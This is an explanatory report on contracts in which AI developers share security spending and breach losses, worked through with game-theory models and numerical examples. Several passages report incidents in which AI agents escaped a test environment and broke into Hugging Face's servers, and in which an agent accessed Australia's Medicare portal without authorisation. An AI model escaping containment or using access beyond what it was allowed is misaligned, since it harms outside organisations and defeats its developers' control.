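# Joint security investment and loss-sharing contracts between AI developers

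## What the contract is and who it would bind

A joint security investment and loss-sharing contract is an agreement between companies that suffer when one of the others has a security failure. They agree beforehand how much each will spend on safeguards, who will pay, and how to divide the loss if a failure happens anyway. AI developers are candidates for such a contract because an attack on one developer, or a crime that someone commits with its model, can cost its rivals money too. Bakshi and Kleindorfer (2009), in *Co-opetition and investment for supply-chain resilience*, modelled the same problem for two firms in a supply chain that both lose money when a terrorist attack or a natural disaster interrupts it. The firms bargain over jointly financing precautions before the event and sharing the losses after it.

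In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems and had lowered their guardrails for the test. Metz reports in *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* that the models exploited a flaw in another vendor's software to escape their closed test environment and reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers, to get secret information they could use in the test. Hugging Face had to handle the clean-up. Jacobs reports in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that commercial AI tools refused to process the attack code, so the company ran an open model on its own systems to review more than 17,000 actions by the intruding agents.

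Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, did not sue. He asked OpenAI to release the full record of what its agents had done, and to commit $100 million worth of computing power so that the Hugging Face community could build defences. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*. (The $100 million is what Delangue asked for, and no measure of what the intrusion cost.)

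One of the agents obtained an access key and used it to move deeper into Hugging Face's network, which tighter security at Hugging Face might have stopped. But Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI isolated its tests, and Jacobs notes that some security researchers blame a misconfigured test environment. Delangue had to ask for compensation publicly, after the incident. With a contract, the two companies would have agreed beforehand how much OpenAI should spend on isolating such tests, whether Hugging Face should contribute, and what OpenAI would owe if the isolation failed.

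From here on, a breach means a successful attack on a developer, such as the theft of its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) or a takeover of its systems. A misuse loss is the cost to developers when someone uses a model to do harm. A spillover loss is money one developer loses because of a breach or misuse at another.

### The parts of the contract

The contract starts with a spending plan, in which each developer commits to particular safeguards, meaning any spending that lowers the chance of a breach or of misuse. The developer that installs a safeguard need not pay for all of it. If a weakness at a small developer threatens a large one, the large one's cheapest protection may be to help pay for better safeguards at the small one.

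The next part of the contract is an upfront payment, made when the contract starts regardless of what happens later. It is meant to make signing worthwhile for a developer that would otherwise spend more than it gets back.

The loss-sharing clause determines who bears the losses from a breach. Under a pooling clause, the developers split every loss in fixed proportions, wherever the breach occurred. Under a responsible-party clause, the developer that suffered the breach bears its own loss and compensates the others for theirs. The choice strongly affects how careful each developer is because of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when others bear part of the loss and cannot see how much care is taken.

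The developers also need a way to check compliance. An invoice for security software is weak evidence that anyone configured it properly, so the contract has to give an outside auditor or the other developers the right to inspect each developer's security. Rival developers have given each other limited access before. In 2025 OpenAI ran safety tests on two of Anthropic's Claude models, and Anthropic tested four of OpenAI's models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic reported that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned with safety goals than its own models, and that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more vulnerable in simulated abuse tests. This precedent is encouraging but limited, because testing how a model behaves is much less intrusive than inspecting the network where a competitor keeps its weights.

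The contract binds only the developers that sign it. In the Hugging Face case, the vendor whose software had the flaw would not have been a party to any contract between the two companies, and neither would any customers or members of the public who were harmed.

Commercial insurance overlaps with this arrangement but doesn't replace it. An insurer takes a premium and pays claims with its own money, while in a loss-sharing contract the payments between the developers sum to zero, a condition called budget balance. Insurers can reward good security with lower premiums, but *Interdependent Security* (Heal, Kunreuther and Orszag, 2002) describes a problem with this in the case of airlines. If a lax airline transfers an unscreened bag that explodes on a second airline's plane, the lax airline's insurer ought to pay, because otherwise the lax airline has no reason to improve, but it is hard to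 prove which airline the bag came from. After the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 in 1988, it took considerable forensic work to establish that the bomb had come in a bag transferred from another airline. A responsible-party clause has the same problem whenever investigators cannot tell where an attack began. Developers could also combine insurance with loss-sharing, as the firms do in Bakshi and Kleindorfer's model, where they share only the losses left over after insurance payouts.

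A merger would put all the losses on one owner, who would then have reason to protect both businesses properly. It would also end the competition between them, which is a lot to give up for better security. Nor does merging guarantee that security improves. Heal and colleagues imagine a company with two plants, where an accident at either would bankrupt the whole firm. If the division running each plant looks after only its own employees, it still spends too little on safety, because an accident at the other plant could put them out of work anyway. Head office therefore has to set the safety budget for both.

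A pact to share information is much easier to sign than a contract to share security costs and losses. Developers that warn each other about new attacks can defend themselves more cheaply. But they don't pay each other under such a pact, so each developer's only reason to spend on security is still to avoid its own losses.

### Two developers, A and B

A hypothetical example shows how a contract can create a gain. Developers A and B are considering a one-year contract. Each can spend $10 million, $20 million or $40 million on safeguards, which leaves it with a 20%, 10% or 5% chance of a breach that year, respectively. A is the larger company and has more to lose from a breach.

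| | Loss to A | Loss to B | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach at A | 90 | 30 | 500 |
| Breach at B | 80 | 60 | 500 |

A's expected cost is its spending plus each possible loss multiplied by that loss's probability, and B's is calculated the same way. If both developers spend 10, A's expected cost is 10 + 0.2 × 90 + 0.2 × 80 = 44, and B's is 10 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.2 × 30 = 28. A would not pay exactly 44 in any year. It would pay 10 in most years and at least 90 or 100 in a bad year, depending on which loss occurs.

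A and B are both risk-neutral, which means they care only about that average, so a certain loss of 18 and a 20% chance of losing 90 are equally bad to them. A real company might well pay extra to avoid a loss that could ruin it. The assumption is useful because risk-neutral developers gain nothing from spreading a loss, which is the ordinary reason for buying insurance. Any benefit A and B get from a contract therefore has to come from better spending on safeguards.

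Suppose A considers raising its spending from 10 to 20. Its chance of a breach would fall by ten percentage points, saving A 9 on average, which is less than the extra 10 it would spend. But B would also save 3, bringing the combined saving to 12. B's saving is an externality, an effect of A's decision on someone who has no part in making it. The problem is greater when B considers the same increase, which would save B only 6 and A 8.

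So both spend 10. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing only its own choice. In security spending, it is the non-cooperative outcome. It is easy to find here because A's best choice does not depend on what B does. In the airline case, the best choice does depend on what others do, because screening bags is worth less to an airline if unscreened bags keep arriving from other airlines. One airline's neglect therefore discourages the rest. Heal and colleagues add that one well-placed company's investment can also tip all the others into investing. Games in which each player's risk depends on the others' protective spending as well as its own are called interdependent security games.

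An outcome is Pareto efficient if no available change would make somebody better off without making anyone worse off. If A and B can change only their spending, the non-cooperative outcome is Pareto efficient. Raising both budgets to 20 would cut A's expected cost from 44 to 37 but raise B's from 28 to 29, so B would refuse. If A can also pay B, the non-cooperative outcome is no longer efficient, because raising both budgets to 20 with an upfront payment above 1 and below 7 would leave both better off. They would have to bargain over the exact amount, and one standard answer is the Nash bargaining solution, the agreement that maximises the product of their gains.

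The developers minimise their combined expected cost by spending 20 each, which is the joint optimum. That combined cost excludes the 500 that a breach at either company costs everybody else. Including it raises the optimal spending to 40 each, which is the social optimum.

| | Spending by each | Expected cost to A | Expected cost to B | Expected harm to outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
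| Non-cooperative outcome | 10 | 44 | 28 | 200 | 272 |
| Joint optimum, before any payment | 20 | 37 | 29 | 100 | 166 |
| Social optimum | 40 | 48.5 | 44.5 | 50 | 143 |

With these figures, the contract halves the harm outsiders can expect, although neither A nor B had them in mind. But A and B have no reason to go on to 40, because that would raise their combined cost from 66 to 93 and the people it protects are not paying.

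### What developers already do together

As of December 2026, the main standing arrangement between frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), listed six members in testimony that June: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All the members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, and the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the sharing as voluntary. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists the three kinds of information covered: flaws in models, such as ways to get round their safeguards; threats, such as the methods of particular attackers; and dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons.

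Members have used it to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026. In an issue brief published in May, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) nevertheless called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage sharing. A loss-sharing contract would need more candour, since developers would be handing over evidence that could cost them money.

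The Forum also has an AI Safety Fund. This is the nearest thing in its programme to joint investment, but funding research that anyone can use is different from funding a rival's security. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies called for "collective action" on cyber defence in an open letter, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

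On 9 November 2026, six governments and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists among the companies Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Hugging Face, which signed less than four months after the intrusion. The signatories promised to strengthen early warnings and the reporting of serious incidents, including cyber incidents and possible losses of control over AI systems, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Governments also promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, which could eventually change what developers owe with or without a contract.

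The Call is not binding. The law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau, quoted in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, expects it to fail unless regulators follow it up. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta are not signatories. Only three of the Forum's six members (Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed it.

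Anthropic and OpenAI went a little further on 5 December, disclosing in a joint statement published by OpenAI that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to newer standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended, and both are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. A joint spending plan would contain measures like these, but each company announced them for its own systems, and neither mentioned sharing the cost.

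None of these arrangements, as publicly described, requires one developer to pay for another's losses. Two developers could have a private contract that does, and it would not appear in those descriptions.

### The order of the work

The first step in drafting such a contract is to identify who loses what after a breach, because every later step depends on it. The second is to estimate what each developer would spend on security without a contract, which is the baseline for measuring the gain from signing. The developers can then divide that gain and write a loss-sharing clause that gives each of them a reason to keep to the agreed spending even when nobody monitors it. These steps assume that developers A and B know each other's breach probabilities. Real developers don't, and one with private information about its own security can use it to get better terms. With more than two developers,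 keeping members in is also a problem, because a company may prefer to stay out and benefit from safeguards that the others pay for. The last step is to account for third parties, once it is clear how much the developers would do in their own interest.

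## Identifying the losses developers impose on each other

A failure at one developer can cost the others money in several ways, and different safeguards would help with each. Some of these ways are much better documented than others.

### Stolen weights and methods

A thief who copies a developer's weights gets most of what the developer paid to create. Training a frontier model takes hundreds of millions of dollars in computing power, data and engineering, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), and a theft could erase years of technological lead. The theft also harms the developer's rivals. If developers A and B sell similar products, a company running a stolen copy of A's model has no training costs to recover and can undercut them both. The thief could also remove the model's safeguards and pass it to people who use it to attack B.

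The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reported no documented case of such a theft as of December 2025, and none appears to have come to light by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that none has happened, since copying a file leaves the original in place and the developer may never notice. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), relaying the Financial Times, reports that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three on a five-point scale from RAND, a US research organisation. Companies at that level can withstand conventional attacks but remain vulnerable to espionage by technically advanced states.

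A competitor can also take a developer's methods without taking its weights, by training a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one (distillation). Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, describes a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move reasoning traces (the working a model produces on the way to an answer) between models. The researchers were demonstrating the flaw and stole nothing, but moving traces this way could make distillation cheaper.

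How much developer B loses when developer A's model is stolen depends heavily on who steals it. A criminal who wants a ransom may never run the model, while a company or state with enough hardware to run it at scale would compete with both developers.

### Shared suppliers and software

Developers buy from many of the same companies, so one attack on a supplier can hurt several of them. Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two intrusions in October 2026. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that in the second, the attackers broke into an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, moved from there to the company's development machines and reached customers' data. Notion, which makes workplace software, announced that the breaches had affected some of its own customers.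 Some of those customers may have lost data through Fireworks' cloud provider.

The first intrusion is the closest publicly known case to a theft of weights. In some cases the attackers accessed datasets and partly built AI models, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, citing Bloomberg. But Fireworks is not a frontier developer, and UNN does not identify the files as frontier weights.

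OpenAI's intrusion at Hugging Face could have spread to other developers, because they download models and datasets from there. If OpenAI's agents had altered a popular model, every company that downloaded it would have been affected. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026), and ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that the breach exposed internal datasets and user credentials. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines and confirmed that its supply chain was intact, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol escaped test environment, breached Hugging Face during evaluation* (2026).

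When attackers break into a supplier that A and B both use, both lose money, but neither caused the other's loss, so the contract should treat it as a common shock rather than a spillover. It becomes a spillover if one developer's failure made the break-in possible, as OpenAI's test did at Hugging Face. Even for a common shock, A and B could agree to pay jointly for an audit of the supplier and include it in the spending plan. Shared warnings would not replace the audit. Bono (2026) points out in *The Adversarial Discount* that a supplier's compromise passes to its customers automatically, so shared intelligence only helps them catch what the attacker does next.

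### Attacks that transfer between models

A jailbreak written for one model may work on another. Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange jailbreaks, which they would have little reason to do if each jailbreak worked on only one company's models. Each developer therefore has a stake in how quickly the others notice a new jailbreak and share it.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, model an extreme case in which many AI agents run on the same model. A single fault hits all of them at once, and adding more agents does not dilute the risk. Using different models helps because an exploit that works on one may fail on another. Nagaraj and Lee also find that when attacks can spread between organisations, the organisations spend too little on prevention, and that the shortfall is larger when attacks can spread further.

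The model's numbers are illustrative, so it shows how attack transfer could cause losses but does not measure actual losses. There seems to be no public case of a developer losing money because attackers perfected a method on a rival's model and then used it against the developer's own.

### Regulation after another developer's incident

The clearest spillover of 2026 came through regulation. In June an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained unauthorised access to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI says it learned of this in August. It told the government on 10 September, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*. OpenAI's own review found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records.

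On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, accepted every recommendation of a government review of the breach. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* lists the main ones. AI companies will have to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour (roughly, a model acting against its developer's intentions). The government will consider changing criminal law to cover serious misconduct. A new regulator will evaluate models independently and be able to impose significant penalties.

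OpenAI's rivals will have to follow these rules too. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* adds that the rules include compulsory evaluation of open models, whose developers had no part in the breach. OpenAI will probably escape punishment, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*, and government sources cited by The Insider thought it unlikely that the company had broken Australian law. So Anthropic could lose about as much from the incident as OpenAI does. Both companies had partnerships with large data centres that were waiting for government clearance. Policy experts in TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) said that planning authorities may now care more about whether a company benefits the community it operates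 in.

But most of the cost of Australia's AI rules should not be attributed to OpenAI, because the government was already writing some before Prime Minister Albanese revealed the breach in September. In July, his *AI in Australia's interests* promised a list of consumer safety priorities. The list, published by the Attorney-General's Department, included a digital duty of care, which would make AI companies build in safety and deal with potential harm in advance. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) dates the list to 20 July and notes that parliament appointed a committee on 20 August to review whether existing law was adequate.

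The breach plausibly added the duty to report incidents, and perhaps tougher penalties. Even the reporting duty may not count as a loss, since OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament in October that they would welcome one. If the new rules cost a rival $10 million a year, and there was a 60% chance that Australia would have adopted them even without the breach, then the breach accounts for $4 million of that.

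The Hugging Face intrusion has had a smaller political effect so far. US Congressman Greg Casar responded by calling for mandatory safety testing and disclosure of security incidents, according to TechCentral's *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*. Estimating that spillover would require multiplying the cost of such a law by the chance that the incident gets it passed, which is much harder to judge than the cost of a law a government has already announced.

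### Lost trust, and gains from a rival's trouble

Customers may also lose trust in AI companies generally after one of them fails. Newcomer's *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger* describes an uproar over AI safety in September 2026 and credits the Hugging Face hack with stirring up talk of rogue AI. But whistleblowers were making headlines in the same week, so it is hard to tell how much of the uproar OpenAI's failure caused. Newcomer also describes a benefit to OpenAI and Anthropic, because cyber-defence was about to become a major line of business for them and fear of AI attacks helps sell it.

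One developer's trouble can make another richer, most simply when a breached developer's customers move to its rival. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models how this kind of competition affects safety spending. In the model, one provider sells access to its AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The provider first chooses how much to spend on safety training. Each firm then bargains with the provider over the access fee, decides whether to add its own safety training, and competes for customers. More safety training lowers a firm's cost per sale by reducing accidents.

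With two firms, the first firm's sales are proportional to

q₁ = (2 − γ − 2c₁ + γc₂) / (4 − γ²)

and its profit, before fixed costs, is proportional to the square of q₁. Here c₁ and c₂ are the firms' costs per sale, on a scale where a customer values the first unit at 1, and γ runs from 0 to 1 as the products become more alike. Because c₂ enters with a plus sign, the first firm earns more when the second firm's costs rise. If both costs start at 0.4 and the second firm's goes up to 0.5, the first firm's profit rises by 11% when γ is 0.5, and by 29% when γ is 0.9.

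A firm that makes its product safer takes customers from its rivals, so it gains much more than the industry as a whole does. Tsoy therefore finds that competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. With two firms and γ at 0.9, a change in one firm's costs affects its own profit 1.8 times as much as it affects their combined profit. Firms in this position could raise their joint profit by agreeing to spend less on safety, whereas a joint investment contract is supposed to make them spend more.

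The provider, by contrast, may spend too little on safety training, because the training benefits every firm that uses the model and the provider recovers only part of that benefit in fees. The firms would then be willing to pay it collectively to do more. A joint contract could produce that payment, whereas bargaining over fees one firm at a time does not.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risk. The accidents in the model are smaller errors, such as toxic output or unqualified advice, and more training data makes them steadily rarer. None of them leads to stolen weights or new regulation. The main model also has only one provider, whereas A and B are competing providers. The model is a reasonable guide to what happens when customers switch after an ordinary failure, but it is a poor guide to what A loses when somebody steals B's weights.

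A rival's security can also harm a developer before any breach. If A improves its defences, attackers looking for the most profitable target may turn to B. Bono argues that companies therefore spend too much on private defence, which partly just moves attacks to other companies, and too little on shared threat intelligence, which helps everybody. This is a conjecture, because Bono's formal model has only one attacker and one defender. If it is right, B could be worse off after helping to pay for A's safeguards.

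### Whose spending protects the group

Whether B should help pay for A's safeguards therefore depends on how the two companies' defences combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* distinguishes three forms: total effort, weakest link and best shot. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*, add weakest target. In their models, a player's expected loss is the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage and by the share of attacks the defences fail to stop. The forms differ in whose effort determines that share.

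| Form | What determines protection | Whose extra dollar protects the group | AI channel it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | The sum or average of everyone's effort | Anyone's, so the developer that can do the work most cheaply should spend it | Pooled intelligence about attacks |
| Weakest link | The lowest effort | Only the least protected developer's | Regulation of everybody after one developer's incident |
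| Best shot | The highest effort | Only the developer's with the strongest effort | Finding a flaw in software that all of them use |
| Weakest target | Each developer's effort compared with the others', since the attacker picks the lowest | The least protected developer's, if it stops the attack and doesn't just redirect it | Theft by someone who would accept any frontier model |

When security depends on the developers' total effort, each has an incentive to free ride. In Varian's model, only the player with the most to gain per dollar invests, and the total is too low. The problem gets worse in larger groups. Suppose that attacks cost each developer $50 million a year on average and that full protection costs each of them $20 million. In a group of two, a developer's own spending removes half of its expected loss, or $25 million, so it invests. In a group of four, the same spending saves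 it only $12.5 million, so nobody invests, although all four would be better off if everybody did.

With a weakest link, nobody gains by spending more than the least protected member. The players match each other's spending, and they can settle at a low level as easily as at a high one. Grossklags and colleagues show that large groups are fragile. If each member has a 5% chance of doing nothing, the chance that at least one does nothing is about 10% in a group of two and 40% in a group of ten. Paying for a rival's safeguards makes most sense in this case, because a well-protected developer gets nothing from spending more on itself. Regulation creates a roughly similar situation when a government responds to the most careless company by writing rules for the whole industry.

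The best-shot case is different because one good team is enough. After the Hugging Face intrusion, the two companies reported the unknown flaw that OpenAI's models had exploited to the vendor, according to The Indian Express. A fix protects every customer who installs it, and a second team that finds the same flaw adds nothing. The difficulty is deciding who does the work. When identical players choose at the same moment, Grossklags and colleagues find no stable outcome, because everyone wants to protect the group if nobody else does, and as soon as someone does, the rest want to stop. Side payments can solve this in a small group, so an upfront payment to the developer with the best team would be a sensible use of the contract.

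Under weakest target, each player wants to be slightly better protected than somebody else. If an attack on the weakest player always succeeds, no set of fixed spending levels is stable. If good enough protection can defeat the attack, full protection by everyone can be stable, as long as it costs no more than limiting the damage in other ways, such as keeping backups. Backups don't help a developer whose weights someone has copied. OpenAI and Anthropic have similar security ratings, if ProtoThema's report is right. If only one of them improved its security, thieves might mainly turn to the other, so a plan that improved both would be worth more than either company's plan alone. However, a state that wanted both companies' models would attack both anyway.

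Real attacks mix these forms. A thief who would settle for any frontier model picks the least protected developer, as in the weakest-target form, but competition from the stolen model hurts every developer, as in the weakest-link form. Developers A and B are a simpler case than any of the four forms, because neither one's spending changes the other's chance of a breach. Each affects the other only through the losses that follow a breach.

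### Estimating a spillover loss

To estimate what a failure at A would cost B, the two companies could work through this list:

1. Define the event. A theft of A's weights and a break-in by one of A's agents at some other organisation have different consequences for B. A contract that covered only attacks on the developers' own systems would miss the Medicare case.
2. List the ways in which the event could cost B money. Leave out losses that A could not have prevented, such as most breaches at a shared supplier.
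3. Estimate what B would pay after the event and what it would have paid anyway, and count only the difference.
4. Multiply each cost by the chance that it follows from the event. Most incidents do not lead to a new law.
5. Look for double counting. The sales B loses because customers distrust AI may be the same sales it loses because a regulator delays its product.
6. Subtract B's gains, such as customers who leave A.
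7. Estimate separately whether A's safeguards change the chance of an attack on B. This belongs in the spending plan, because it matters even in years when nobody breaches A.

The estimates will be rough. No theft of frontier weights has been confirmed, so developers have to use judgement to estimate how often one happens and how large the losses would be. A breach's technical severity is a poor guide to the losses it causes. Albanese described the Medicare breach as minor, according to HeadTopics, but it still led to a new regulator.

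The developers also have reasons to distort their estimates. B can claim more compensation if it overstates what a breach at A would cost it, and A has an incentive to understate that cost. An outside auditor can check B's spending on incident response, but nobody can observe the customers B would have had without the breach.

A spending plan can be right even if the estimate of B's loss is far off. In the example, a breach at A costs B 30, but spending 20 at A would minimise the two companies' combined cost for any loss to B between 10 and 310. The compensation that B could claim under a responsible-party clause is much more sensitive to the estimate, rising by a dollar for every dollar added to it.

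## Estimating what each developer would spend alone

Without a contract, a developer keeps spending on safeguards until another dollar would reduce its own expected losses by less than a dollar.

Three budgets are too few for this calculation, so from here on A and B can spend any amount. The figures below, still in millions of dollars, replace the earlier ones. Each developer starts with a 20% chance of a breach during the year. Lowering that chance by *r* costs 5,000*r*², so the first percentage point costs 0.5, ten points cost 50, and removing the risk entirely would cost 200. Each further point costs more than the last because a sensible security team starts with the cheapest fixes.

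| | Loss to A | Loss to B | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach at A | 1,000 | 200 | 1,200 |
| Breach at B | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The losses add up. If both developers suffer a breach in the same year, A loses 1,600 and B loses 600.

### Spending alone and spending together

Call the reduction that A buys *a*, and the reduction that B buys *b*. A's expected cost is

5,000*a*² + 1,000(0.20 − *a*) + 600(0.20 − *b*)

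B's choice affects only the last term, so A can ignore it when setting its own budget. Each percentage point A removes saves it 10. The tenth point costs 9.5 and the eleventh would cost 10.5, so A stops at ten points. In calculus terms, A sets its marginal cost, 10,000*a*, equal to its own loss of 1,000, which gives *a* = 0.10. B does the same with its own loss of 400 and gets *b* = 0.04.

Replacing each developer's own loss with the combined loss gives the joint optimum of *a* = 1,200/10,000 = 0.12 and *b* = 1,000/10,000 = 0.10.

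| | Spending alone | Joint optimum, before any payment |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a breach at A | 10% | 8% |
| Chance of a breach at B | 16% | 10% |
| A's spending on safeguards | 50 | 72 |
| B's spending on safeguards | 8 | 50 |
| A's expected cost | 246 | 212 |
| B's expected cost | 92 | 106 |
| Combined expected cost | 338 | 318 |

A contract can therefore gain the pair at most 20. Of this, 18 comes from raising *b* from 0.04 to 0.10, which costs 42 and saves 60 (24 for B and 36 for A). The other 2 comes from raising *a* from 0.10 to 0.12, which costs 22 and saves 24. The gain from raising *b* is larger because B spends very little alone, even though a breach at B costs A more than it costs B.

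With this cost curve, the gain from correcting one developer's spending is the square of the spillover loss, divided by 20,000, so halving the spillover cuts the gain to a quarter. If two developers' failures barely affect each other, the gain may not cover the legal fees. The gain also shrinks when safeguards are more expensive. If every reduction cost twice as much, the contract would gain 10 instead of 20.

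A wrong estimate of the spillover still does limited damage to the spending plan. If A and B believed that a breach at B cost A 300 when it really cost 600, they would choose *b* = 0.07 and get 13.5 of the available 18.

Without a payment, B would lose 14 by moving to the joint optimum, while A would gain 34. B will therefore refuse unless A pays it at least 14 upfront, and A will pay no more than 34. They would have to bargain over the exact amount. But the payment gives B no reason to keep its side of the deal. Once B has the money, it could save 18 by quietly going back to *b* = 0.04, which would cost A 36.

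Real developers don't know their cost curves this well, but a developer's existing budget is one rough check on the losses it claims. Suppose B spends 8 on safeguards but says that a breach would cost it 800. A developer with that much to lose would spend 32, so B may have exaggerated the loss, or its safeguards may be less effective than the curve implies. B's budget is no evidence of what a breach at B would cost A, because B ignores that cost when it sets the budget.

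### If B profits from a breach at A

Suppose instead that a breach at A helps B, because enough of A's customers switch to B for it to gain 200. A would still spend the same amount alone, because its own loss is still 1,000. But the pair's combined loss falls to 800, so the spending plan that minimises their combined cost now has *a* = 0.08. A contract that sets this plan raises the chance of a breach at A from 10% to 12%.

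B would in effect pay A to be less careful. A would save 18 on safeguards but lose 20 more from breaches on average, while B would gain 4, leaving the pair 2 better off. Competing firms in Tsoy's model have the same incentive.

A and B could include a clause that forbids either from spending less than it would alone, and they would lose only 2 of their combined gain of 20. The other 18 comes from B cutting its own chance of a breach from 16% to 10%, which it would still do under the clause. Anyone reviewing a contract between close competitors should look for a clause like this, because customers have a large reason to want it and the pair would make slightly more money without it.

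### When a loss can happen only once

A and B can each ignore the other's budget because their losses add up. They no longer can if a loss can happen only once. In the airline game of Heal and colleagues, a bomb from another airline's bag does no further damage to a plane that has already exploded. Suppose a regulator permanently takes a developer's model off the market after a serious incident, and sometimes a rival's similar model too. This would be a rough equivalent for AI developers, because a second incident couldn't remove the same model again.

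Suppose two identical developers each have 1,000 to lose. An unprotected developer has a 20% chance of causing its own loss and a 10% chance of causing the other's. Protection costs 190 and removes both risks, but not the risk of a loss that starts at the other developer. (Heal and colleagues use the same figures, except that protection costs 185.) If neither developer protects itself, each expects to lose 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 through its own failures. In the remaining 80% of cases, there is a 10% chance that the other developer causes the loss, which adds 0.8 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 80.

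| One developer's expected cost | The other protects itself | The other does not |
|---|---|---|
| It protects itself | 190 | 290 |
| It does not | 200 | 280 |

If the other developer protects itself, a developer pays less by doing the same (190 against 200). If the other doesn't, it pays less by going without protection (280 against 290). So there are two Nash equilibria, one in which both protect themselves and one in which neither does, and each developer pays 90 more in the second.

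Protection is worth less to a developer when the other developer is unprotected, because the loss can still come from the other developer. Removing a 20% chance of losing 1,000 is worth 200 if the other developer is protected. If the other is unprotected, the loss would have happened anyway 10% of the time, so protection is worth only 180. The cost of protection therefore determines what kind of contract, if any, the two developers need.

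| Cost of protection | Without a contract | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Below 180 | Both protect themselves | Nothing |
| 180 to 200 | Both do or neither does | Assurance that the other will |
| 200 to 280 | Neither does, though both would be better off if both did | An enforceable commitment |
| Above 280 | Neither does, and this is cheapest for the pair | Nothing |

Between 200 and 280, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does.

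When protection costs between 180 and 200, a developer needs more assurance that the other developer will protect itself as the cost approaches 200. At a cost of 190, protection is the better choice if the developer thinks the other is more than 50% likely to protect itself. At 185 it needs only 25% confidence, but at 198 it needs 90%. At 198, a friendly announcement from the other developer probably wouldn't be enough, but an auditor's report might be.

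At a cost of 190, neither developer has to pay the other. Each needs evidence that the other has installed its protection, and after that neither has a reason to drop out, because doing so would raise its expected cost from 190 to 200. In the running example, by contrast, B's cheapest choice is still *b* = 0.04 no matter how much A promises to spend, so A has to pay B and then make sure that B does the work.

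Developers could find out which problem they have by privately asking each other whether they would buy more safeguards if their rivals did. If they would, they should start with mutual inspection, which is easier to negotiate than payments. Many pairs will have both problems, since a breach can cause some losses that add up and others that happen only once.

### More developers, and tipping

With more than two developers, it matters whether one failure can hurt only one other developer or all of them. In the airline case, a dangerous bag can reach only one other plane. If there are *n* airlines and none of the others screens its bags, the loss an airline can expect from them is

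*L* × {1 − [1 − *q*/(*n* − 1)]ⁿ⁻¹}

where *L* is the loss and *q* is the chance that an unprotected airline passes on a bomb. As *n* grows, this approaches (1 − e⁻*q*)*L*. Even if every unprotected airline is certain to pass on a bomb (*q* = 1), it approaches only 63% of *L*. The value of screening one's own bags then falls by 63%, to 37% of what it would be if nobody else posed a risk. (The introduction to Heal and Kunreuther's later paper on tipping gives 63% as the share that remains, but its own formula gives 37%.)

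A computer virus can infect every machine on a network. Heal and colleagues show that the expected loss from the others is then *L* × [1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻¹], which approaches the whole of *L* as the network grows. The value of protecting one machine falls towards zero. With the figures used above (a loss of 1,000, an own risk of 20% and a 10% chance of passing the loss on), the two cases separate quickly:

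| Number of developers | Value of protection if nobody else has it, airline case | Same, computer case |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180 | 180 |
| 6 | 181 | 118 |
| 10 | 181 | 77 |
| 20 | 181 | 27 |

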